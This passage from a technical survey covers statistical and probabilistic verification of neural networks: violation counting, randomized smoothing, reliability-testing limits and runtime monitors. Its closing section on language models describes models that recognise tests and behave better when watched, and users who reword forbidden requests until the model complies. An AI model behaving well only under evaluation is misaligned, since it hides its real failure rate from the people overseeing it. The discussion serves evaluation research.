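Marzari and colleagues count violations by calling a verifier twice on each box of inputs. One call looks for an input that violates the property, and the other looks for one that satisfies it. If no input violates the property, the box's violation rate is 0, and if no input satisfies it, the rate is 1. Otherwise, the method cuts the box in half and examines each part.

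Cutting the input box into smaller boxes bounds how often the four-neuron example network violates the property "every input with x1 between 0.2 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 1 gets class 1", where ties count as violations. An earlier proof showed that the lower half of the box, below x2 = 0, has no violations. In the top quarter, above x2 = 0.5, every input violates the property. The remaining quarter is mixed, so the violation rate is between 25% and 50%. More cuts would bring the bounds closer to the true rate of 13/35, or about 37%. But the boundary between the classes is a slanted line, so some boxes will always straddle it, and the cutting ends only because of the grid.

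The method quickly becomes too slow. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the exact count took three to four hours. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

### Approximate counts

An approximate counter has an error tolerance ε and an error probability δ. Its estimate must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a true count of 1,000, the estimate must fall between 909 and 1,100 at least 95% of the time.

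A bound on relative error is hard to meet when violations are rare. If the count is zero, the estimate must be zero, so an approximate counter also decides, with high probability, whether the property is true. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* that no polynomial-time sampling method can meet this bound for every network unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms.

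Their tool, NPAQ, uses a SAT solver instead. It handles binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose activation is a step function. NPAQ translates the network and the property into a Boolean formula, then uses random conditions to divide the solutions into buckets of roughly equal size. For example, the condition "an odd number of these inputs are 1" keeps about half of the solutions, so ten such conditions create 1,024 buckets. The solver lists every solution in one bucket, and NPAQ multiplies that count by the number of buckets to estimate the total. If one bucket out of 1,024 holds 40 solutions, the estimate is about 41,000.

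Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. It solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each. Some networks contained a planted backdoor, which could work on a significantly different share of the test images than of all possible inputs with the trigger. Neither share is clearly the right measure, since NPAQ gives every input equal weight and most possible images are noise that no user would submit.

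For ordinary ReLU networks, Marzari and colleagues' CountingProVe computes a lower bound on the violation rate. It samples violations, cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining box is small enough for a quick exact count. After s cuts, any given violation is still in the box with probability 2⁻ˢ, so multiplying the count by 2ˢ gives the right answer on average, even if the cuts divide the violations unevenly.

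To get a lower bound, CountingProVe also multiplies the result by 2^(−β) for a small β, so the average result is 2^(−β) times the true count. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c, so a single run overestimates the count with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe takes the smallest of t independent results, which is too high only if all of them are. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this happens with probability at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. Counting the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound on the violation rate in the same way. Marzari and colleagues claim 99% confidence for the whole interval, but either bound can fail, so their argument supports only 98.4%.

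They applied this to the ACAS Xu rule about a distant, much slower intruder, which Reluplex had refuted for most networks. For one network, they calculated in four hours that the violation rate was between 2.35% and 5.22%. The exact count timed out after 24 hours.

Plain sampling would do better here. If 4% of 100,000 uniformly drawn inputs violated the rule, the 99% Clopper–Pearson interval would be about 0.3 percentage points wide, and running such a small network 100,000 times takes seconds. Both intervals have some probability of error, and both assume a uniform distribution over a box, which doesn't match how often aircraft meet in each configuration.

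### Bounds on a probability

Branch and bound can give bounds on the probability of a violation without sampling error. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and divides the input space into boxes. It uses CROWN, the incomplete verifier described earlier, to try to prove that every input in a box is safe or that every input is unsafe. For independent inputs, the probability of a box is easy to calculate as a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound.

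The method uses random samples only to decide where to cut an undecided box. It runs the network on inputs from the box, keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety boundary, and fits a regression tree whose splits become the new cuts. Bad samples slow the search but don't affect whether the bounds are correct.

Li and colleagues tested a rule about "clear of conflict" on nine ACAS Xu networks. With a GPU, the method took between 47 and 386 seconds per network and left between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points undecided. For one network, it showed that the probability of safety was at least 98.5%. Simply halving the longest side of each box gave no result within two hours. On smaller rocket-landing networks with nine inputs, the undecided share ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points, and the worst bounds gave very little information.

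Splitting on neurons works better when there are many inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) checks whether a network keeps the right prediction with probability at least 95% when Gaussian noise is added to an image. Each split creates one branch where a neuron is on and another where it is off. In each branch, linear bounds on the network give lower and upper bounds on the probability that an input produces the assumed neuron states and is classified correctly. Adding these up over all branches gives lower and upper bounds on the overall probability. BaB-prob stops when the overall lower bound reaches 95% or the upper bound falls below 95%. The two bounds are equal in a branch with no undecided neurons, so for ReLU networks the method always ends if it can calculate the probabilities exactly.

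Wang and Tsiotras ran two versions of BaB-prob on networks from VNN-COMP 2025, with a limit of 120 seconds per query. The table shows the better version's results beside those of an earlier input-splitting tool by Boetius and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Settled by BaB-prob | Settled by splitting inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 48% | 92% |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 99.8% | 42% |
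| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 784 or 3,072 | 59% | 17% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 57% | 7% |

In these tests, Wang and Tsiotras estimated each branch's probability by random sampling rather than calculating it exactly, which can take a long time for high-dimensional noise. They report an error probability below 0.01% for nearly all problems. Sampling removes much of the method's advantage. If the network correctly classifies all of 180 noisy copies of an image, the zero-failure bound already gives a success probability of at least 95% with the same error probability, without a verifier.

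Each branch in BaB-prob is an activation pattern. The branch's probability is how likely an input is to follow the pattern and meet the postcondition. Dividing this by the pattern's support gives the pattern's precision. With exact probabilities, the same calculation could bound the precision of a pattern that is too hard to prove, though Wang and Tsiotras only apply it to noise around single images.

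### Estimating very rare violations

Plain sampling fails when violations are rare. If their probability is 10⁻¹², it takes about a trillion samples to find one. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multilevel splitting to estimate such small probabilities. Physicists introduced this method in 1951 to estimate how often particles pass through a barrier.

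The method needs a number that measures how close an input comes to violating the property. For robustness, Webb and colleagues use the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. This margin is negative when the prediction is right, and the property fails when it reaches zero. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the chosen distribution, such as uniform noise around an image, and calculate their margins.
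2. Set a level that the highest 10% of the margins reach.
3. Discard all inputs below the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, and reject any step that takes it below the level. This spreads the copies over the inputs above the level.
5. Return to step 2 with the new inputs. When the level reaches zero, multiply together the shares that survived each round.

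Each full round multiplies the estimate by 0.1, so twelve rounds reach 10⁻¹². With 1,000 random steps per input in each round, this takes about 120 million runs of the network instead of trillions.

If the property is true, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

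One comparison of multilevel splitting with formal verification used 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had shown that 172 of the properties were false and 328 true. Multilevel splitting found a counterexample to every false property and reported a violation probability of zero for every true one, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the false ones.

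The largest network tested was an image classifier with about two million parameters, for which an estimate took five to fifteen minutes. The estimates agreed with plain sampling where violations were common enough for a comparison, but there was nothing to check the estimates against when violations were rarer.

Any counterexample found this way is real, so a positive estimate refutes the property, but an estimate of zero doesn't prove it. Suppose the only counterexamples lie in a small pocket surrounded by inputs with very low margins. The first 10,000 inputs will probably all miss the pocket, and the survivors will gather elsewhere, where margins are higher but never reach zero. Repeated runs can then give similar estimates that are all wrong. The minimum of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ applies only to the estimate, so an estimate of zero doesn't show that the true probability is below 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

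The method also has no stated error probability. Its estimates are right on average only if the random steps produce a perfect sample at every level, which a finite number of steps can't ensure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against using it because it "appears to lack formal high-probability guarantees". Webb and colleagues themselves advise against relying on it when an adversary chooses the inputs, since an attacker needs only one counterexample, however rare.

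### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does protect against an adversary, but it changes the classifier to do so. Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an input x, and returns the class that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = c)

Let p be a lower bound on the probability of this top class, with p > ½. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same class for every input whose distance from x is less than

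R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with p. Moving x by a distance r also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and some of them may cross into another class. The top class loses the most probability when the boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to the movement. Its probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above ½ as long as r is less than R. This bound covers every classifier with the same p, so the theorem holds for a network of any size or structure.

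The value of p has to come from samples. Cohen and colleagues run f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then on 100,000 new copies to calculate a lower confidence limit for that class's probability. Using new copies avoids the selection problem that affects patterns chosen for having no exceptions. If all 100,000 agree and the error probability is 0.001, the zero-failure bound, applied here to noisy copies of one input, gives p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and R is about 3.8σ. A million agreeing copies would raise R only to about 4.3σ.

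A support count of 100,000 would limit how often the network fails on inputs like those in the dataset. The same number of noisy copies supports a claim about every change to x smaller than R, including changes that an attacker chooses. But this claim applies only to g, so the original network f may still misclassify an input very close to x. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, also points out that the method certifies a smoothed version of the model. A user who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which needs many runs of f for every prediction.

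Cohen and colleagues applied smoothing to ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, after training it on noisy images. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. At a radius of 0.5, 49% of the test images were correctly classified and certified, and at a radius of 3, 12% were. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so on average as many as ten of every 10,000 certificates could be wrong.

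The radius measures total distance, so it allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 1 allows one value to change from black to white. But an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, and a radius of 0.5 covers an equal change to all of them only if each changes by less than 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Exact verifiers prove stronger robustness properties for changes to every value at once, on the networks they can handle.

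Making a prediction takes less computation than certifying it. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1%. An attacker can make the classifier decline often by making a change just smaller than R that leaves the top two classes almost equally likely.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network around the input, and reports certification nearly ten times faster. Its radii limit the sum of the changes to all pixel values, so they aren't comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, it reports certified accuracies of 86% at a radius of 0.5 and 81% at a radius of 3, compared with 70% and 29% for a method from 2020. These certificates are only as strong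 as the control over the approximation's error, because a linear approximation is not a bound.

### Comparison with a support count

| Method | Claim | Input distribution | Error probability | Largest model reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support count on held-out data | The failure rate is below a limit | The one that produced the data | Chosen by the user, often 5% | CLIP |
| NPAQ | The number of violations is within a factor of 1 + ε | Uniform over all inputs in the region | Chosen by the user | Binarized network, 51,410 parameters |
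| CountingProVe | The violation rate is within an interval | Uniform over a box | At most 0.8% per bound | ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters |
| Probabilistic hulls (Li and colleagues) | The probability of safety is within an interval | Gaussian | None, apart from rounding | ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters |
| BaB-prob | The probability of the right class is at least 95% | Gaussian noise around one input | Mostly below 0.01%, as tested | CIFAR-100 classifiers, up to 3.8 million parameters |
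| Multilevel splitting | None; it gives an estimate | Any that the user can sample | Unknown | Image classifier, about 2 million parameters |
| Randomized smoothing | Every change smaller than R leaves the smoothed classifier's prediction the same | None for the claim; Gaussian noise for the samples | 0.1% per input | ResNet-50, about 25 million parameters |

The model sizes reflect different kinds of limits. Support counts, multilevel splitting and smoothing only require running the network, so they could handle much larger models with proportionally more compute. The other four methods analyse the network's structure and face the same obstacles as exact verifiers.

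## When a count can stand in for a proof

Suppose a solver has timed out on a pattern, and the network has given the right output on every one of n known inputs that follow it. Someone who accepts the pattern on this evidence reasons that n trials without a failure put a limit on the failure rate, and that a rate below the limit is good enough. The argument has four premises:

1. The counted inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use.
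2. Nobody used the counted inputs to select the pattern.
3. The failure rate that the user can tolerate is high enough for n trials to detect.
4. Nobody is searching for failures.

A pattern chosen because it had no failures in a dataset will show none there, whatever its true failure rate. Counting on held-out data avoids this selection bias. The other premises depend on how people will use the network.

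### Inputs like those in use

A failure rate depends on both the network and the distribution of inputs. In the four-neuron example network, the pattern {N11 on} fails on 1/7 of the inputs that follow it when x1 and x2 are uniform between −1 and 1. If users only send positive values, the rate is 4/7, because the whole failing wedge lies in that quarter of the square. If x2 is always negative, the rate is zero and every trial will pass. The pattern {N11 on, N12 off} has been proved, so it has no failures under any distribution.

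Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) describe a real case in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, from their attempt to replicate earlier work. Nine small networks for predicting credit risk were each right on 198 of the 200 test cases published with them. Two failures in 200 trials give a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate. But when they prepared a new test set from the public source of the data, each network was wrong on 33 of 100 cases. Three of four house-price networks improved from about 50% accuracy to between 84% and 88%, and twelve bank-marketing networks hardly changed. The credit networks have identical totals, so they probably gave almost every applicant the same answer. Their accuracy would then depend only on the mix of good and bad risks in the test set.

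Conventional software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

A defender of counting can reply that a moderate shift in inputs raises the failure rate by a limited amount. If no kind of input is more than w times as common in use as in the data, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of w. Restricting the example network to positive inputs makes them four times as common among the inputs that follow {N11 on}, and the failure rate rises by exactly that factor. With 109,417 independent trials and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.003%, so even a tenfold shift would leave a useful limit of 0.03%.

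This reply fails for kinds of input that are missing from the data. If a share η of the inputs in use is of such a kind, the network might fail on all of them, and the limit p rises to roughly p + η. If η is one in a thousand, the 109,417 trials support a limit of about 0.1%, and a hundred times as many trials would hardly lower it. Users can reduce η by collecting the trials where the network will work, for instance by running the network alongside the existing system for a while without acting on its outputs.

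### A failure rate that trials can detect

A user who can accept one failure in 100 needs 299 clean trials. Civil aviation has a far stricter target. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the most frequently quoted requirement is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. As they quote it, the requirement excludes software faults, which they consider unreasonable where engineers quantify other risks. An aircraft has many systems, and they calculate that a single system failing at the target rate would still have about a one in ten chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

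The zero-failure bound requires about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years, for 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need about 900 years to fly that many hours at the annual flying hours implied by the fleet calculation.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examine whether anything could shorten the test. They start from a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. To meet this target, a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second can fail on at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs. The table gives the expected time to the first failure for a system that just meets the target, if each test takes 0.1 seconds.

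| Interval between inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1.14 million years |
| 1 minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 hour | 32 years |
| 1 day | 1.3 years |
| 1 month | 16 days |

Testing is therefore feasible for a system that acts rarely and runs quickly. Butler and Finelli note that such systems are not usually classed as real-time, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

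They also rule out two shortcuts. One is to fix each failure as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A further difficulty with neural networks is that the usual fix, retraining, can change every weight, so the earlier clean trials were of a different network.

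The other shortcut is redundancy. If a system takes the majority vote of three versions of a program, and each version fails independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on only about 3 × 10⁻¹² of inputs. But the assumption of independence needs evidence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. There is at least as much reason to expect shared mistakes from networks trained on the same data.

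Faster computers have weakened one part of this argument. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, so one run takes roughly 26,000 arithmetic operations. If the network runs once a second, showing that it meets a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes about 10¹³ trials without a failure. A processor that performs ten trillion useful operations a second could finish them in under eight hours.

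However, someone has to supply 10¹³ encounters with realistic frequencies and decide whether the advice was right in each. Comparing the network with the original lookup table would show whether the two agree, but not whether the advice is safe. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make this point about software in general. Very extensive simulated testing had become feasible since their first paper, which made doubts about the test equipment and the judge of correctness more important. If there is a 1% chance that the judge misses failures, no number of trials alone can give more than about 99% confidence. The premise about distributions also becomes much stricter when the failure rate must be extremely low. To support a limit of 10⁻⁹ on that rate, the simulator must omit less than a billionth of what happens in use.

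Existing standards give limited help. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. For aviation, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on guidance for machine learning, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but a EUROCAE listing described it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

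How much reliability testing can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget, so there is no universal limit. Littlewood and Strigini complain that later authors credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, which they never proposed. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. The required reliability can also be modest. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

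### Nobody searching for failures

A low failure rate protects users who send inputs at random. It offers much less protection against someone who looks for the inputs that fail. A network with one input x between 0 and 1 and three ReLUs is enough to show the difference:

- N1 = ReLU(x − 0.299999)
- N2 = ReLU(x − 0.3)
- N3 = ReLU(x − 0.300001)
- y = 1 − 2,000,000·(N1 − 2·N2 + N3)

The property is that y > 0 for every x between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is a triangular bump that is zero except within 0.000001 of x = 0.3. At x = 0.3 it reaches 0.000001, so y falls to −1. The property fails for every x from 0.2999995 to 0.3000005, an interval that covers one millionth of the range from 0 to 1.

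If a tester draws 109,417 inputs uniformly, the same number that supported the ACAS Xu pattern, the probability that they all miss the failing interval is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^109,417, or 0.90. The tester would most likely report no failures and an upper limit of 0.003% on the failure rate. That limit is correct, since the true rate is 0.0001%, but an attacker who knows about the bump can send x = 0.3 every time.

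A solver finds the bump by considering the linear pieces of the network:

| Neurons that are on | Range of x | y | Can y be 0 or less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.299999 | 1 | No |
| N1 | 0.299999 to 0.3 | 1 − 2,000,000·(x − 0.299999) | Yes, from 0.2999995 |
| N1 and N2 | 0.3 to 0.300001 | 1 − 2,000,000·(0.300001 − x) | Yes, up to 0.3000005 |
| All three | 0.300001 to 1 | 1 | No |

Splitting on N1 and then N2 is enough to reach a counterexample. If there were no counterexample, three splits would cover all four pieces and complete the proof. Making the bump a thousand times narrower would require a thousand times as many samples for the same chance of a hit, but no extra splits. In practice, rounding limits how narrow a bump can be. Near 0.3, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a bump one billionth wide could fit between two of them and affect only the mathematical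 model of the network.

The solver does well in this comparison because the network has only three neurons. If someone hid the same bump in a large language model, random tests would still miss it, and the solver would time out.

Adversarial examples are the practical version of this problem, and they can occur without a planted bump. Suppose a linear score over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has weights of 1 or −1, each pixel may change by up to δ, and the score must fall by 280δ before the label changes. If every pixel changes by δ in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the standard deviation of the score is 28δ. The probability of a large enough fall is below 10⁻²¹, so no feasible number of random trials would find one. An attacker who moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the score can reduce it by 784δ, so little more than a third of the permitted change is enough.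 Deep networks are not linear, but attackers can follow the gradient of the score in much the same way.

A search can find a network's rare failures even when nobody gains by fooling it. Suppose an engineer uses a model that estimates the noise of an aerofoil to choose the quietest of a million candidate designs. If the model badly underestimates the noise of one design in a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one such design is among the candidates, and it will probably look like the quietest. Counted trials can support a claim that still holds when a search chooses the inputs if a theorem extends the trials to untested inputs, as in randomized smoothing, but a support count comes with no such theorem.

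### The case for counting

The best argument for counts is that they cover inputs that proofs usually omit. A solver can prove only what someone has specified, which for image classifiers is often robustness in a small region around a known image. Geng and colleagues found that in MNIST, a region of the usual size does not reach even the most similar image of the same digit. Proofs around all 60,000 training images would therefore probably cover almost none of the digits that users later write. A sample of those digits would give a limit on the failure rate for the inputs that matter to users.

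A labelled sample also tests whether the network's answers are right, whereas the proofs described so far only establish what the network will answer. Trials on the finished product include the camera, the preprocessing and the rounding errors of the deployed program, all of which a proof about the network's equations leaves out.

Proofs also have an unknown failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Verifier errors in VNN-COMP give some idea of the rate, but that competition's entrants include experimental tools.

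These are good reasons to count even when a proof is available, but a count can't replace a proof in every application. For example, an ACAS Xu network must not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching head-on. This situation is dangerous but rare, so hardly any trials in a representative sample of flights would test the rule. Reluplex could check whether the rule holds at every point in the small region where it applies.

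### Where an error is cheap

The 2019 network shortcut is a reasonable use of unproved patterns. It skipped the layers after the first max-pooling layer whenever an image followed a selected pattern. If Gopinath and colleagues had proved the patterns, the shortcut could not have changed any prediction. With the threshold of 0.98, it cut running time by 22% and added four errors per 1,000 images.

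The error rate rose from 0.57% to 0.97%, a 70% increase, though the loss in accuracy looks small. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a misread digit does, and the developers could measure the effect directly on held-out images. That threshold is one point on a curve they drew using the same images, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. A shortcut from the second max-pooling layer reduced accuracy less but also saved less time, because fewer layers remained to skip.

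Runtime monitoring is another such use. A monitor watches a network in operation and flags predictions that are probably wrong, so that a person or a slower model can check them. If the monitor misses an error, the user is no worse off than without it, provided that nobody has become less careful because of it. Pinconschi and colleagues compared three monitors:

- SelfChecker works out which class each of several inner layers favours and raises an alarm if most of them disagree with the final prediction.
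- DeepInfer works backwards from the output to derive conditions on the inputs, then checks whether a new input violates them unusually often.
- Prophecy trains a decision tree for each layer to predict whether the network is right, and takes a majority vote across the layers.

Pinconschi and colleagues scored the monitors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for random ones. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 80% accuracy, SelfChecker scored 0.68 and Prophecy 0.06. They suspected that Prophecy had been given too few examples of mistakes, since the classifier was highly accurate on its training data. When they gave it a balanced set of right and wrong predictions, its score rose to 0.497. The table uses their counts for 10,000 test images to show what these scores mean for a user.

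| Monitor | Images flagged | Share of errors caught | Error rate among the other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecy, original training data | 277 | 5% | 18.2% |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 2,934 | 74% | 7.5% |
| SelfChecker | 1,490 | 64% | 8.3% |

Without a monitor, about 20% of the predictions are wrong, though the total number of errors varies slightly between the published tables. SelfChecker provides a benefit similar to that of the balanced version of Prophecy and raises half as many alarms. But it took 23 minutes to check the test images, compared with 26 seconds for Prophecy with the original training data. Gopinath and colleagues later reduced Prophecy's running time by about 70% on average by using the decision trees directly instead of searching a list of rules.

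Pinconschi and colleagues rank DeepInfer first overall, but their counts give reason to doubt this ranking. For all 30 networks in the study, the number of correct verdicts attributed to DeepInfer equals the number of inputs the network classified correctly. Its CIFAR-10 results also include 4,401 misclassified images, although the classifier made only 1,955 errors. The scores therefore seem to measure something other than error detection. SelfChecker's results for bank-marketing data have a similar problem, because they are based on 538 errors for one network after another, when most of the networks made about 200. Pinconschi and colleagues themselves complain of unclear metrics and could only partly reproduce DeepInfer's published results.

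A monitor's performance also depends on the distribution of inputs, and Pinconschi and colleagues expect monitors to work mainly on data like the training data. With balanced training data, 51.5% of Prophecy's alarms were justified. If the same monitor were used on a network that errs on only 2% of inputs, and it still caught 74% of errors and wrongly flagged 18% of correct predictions, only about 8% of its alarms would be justified, and users might start to ignore them.

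Gopinath and colleagues also describe using Prophecy's patterns to detect inputs that trigger a backdoor. Errors are more serious in this use, because an attacker who knows the patterns can search for a trigger that avoids them.

### Counted trials for language models

No verifier can prove useful properties of a large language model, so claims about its safety depend largely on counting failures in tests. Testers give the model a set of prompts or tasks, sometimes repeating each one many times, and count the unacceptable responses. The same four premises apply, and each is harder to satisfy for a language model than for a digit classifier.

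If testers sample 100 responses to each of 30 prompts, and the prompt largely determines whether the model fails, the effective number of trials is closer to 30 than to 3,000. With no failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 trials.

Developers can also train on the prompts that caused failures and rerun the same test. The second result doesn't come from held-out data, so they need new prompts to show that the problem is gone.

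The prompts must resemble real use as well. Users bring new tasks, languages and tools after release, and some language models can recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its measured failure rate will be too low. For example, if 1% of a model's responses in ordinary use are unacceptable, but it recognises 90% of tests, never fails in those, and fails at its normal rate in the rest, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, they will find no failures, however many trials they run. Testers can reduce the problem by replaying real conversations or sampling the model's behaviour after release, though a replayed task with simulated tools may still look artificial.

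The number of trials needed to show that a failure rate is tolerable depends on how widely the system is used and how much harm one failure can do. A limit of 0.1% may be enough for mildly inappropriate replies, even though it allows up to 1,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily conversations. For an agent that can delete data or attack other computers, even one failure may be too many, and the number of trials needed approaches that for aviation.

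Some users search for failures on purpose, by rewording a forbidden request until the model complies. About 3,000 trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the true rate is that high, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from each refusal will usually need fewer attempts. Testers can also search for failures and report how much effort it took to break the model, but this measures resistance only to the methods they tried, and a new method may succeed on the first attempt.
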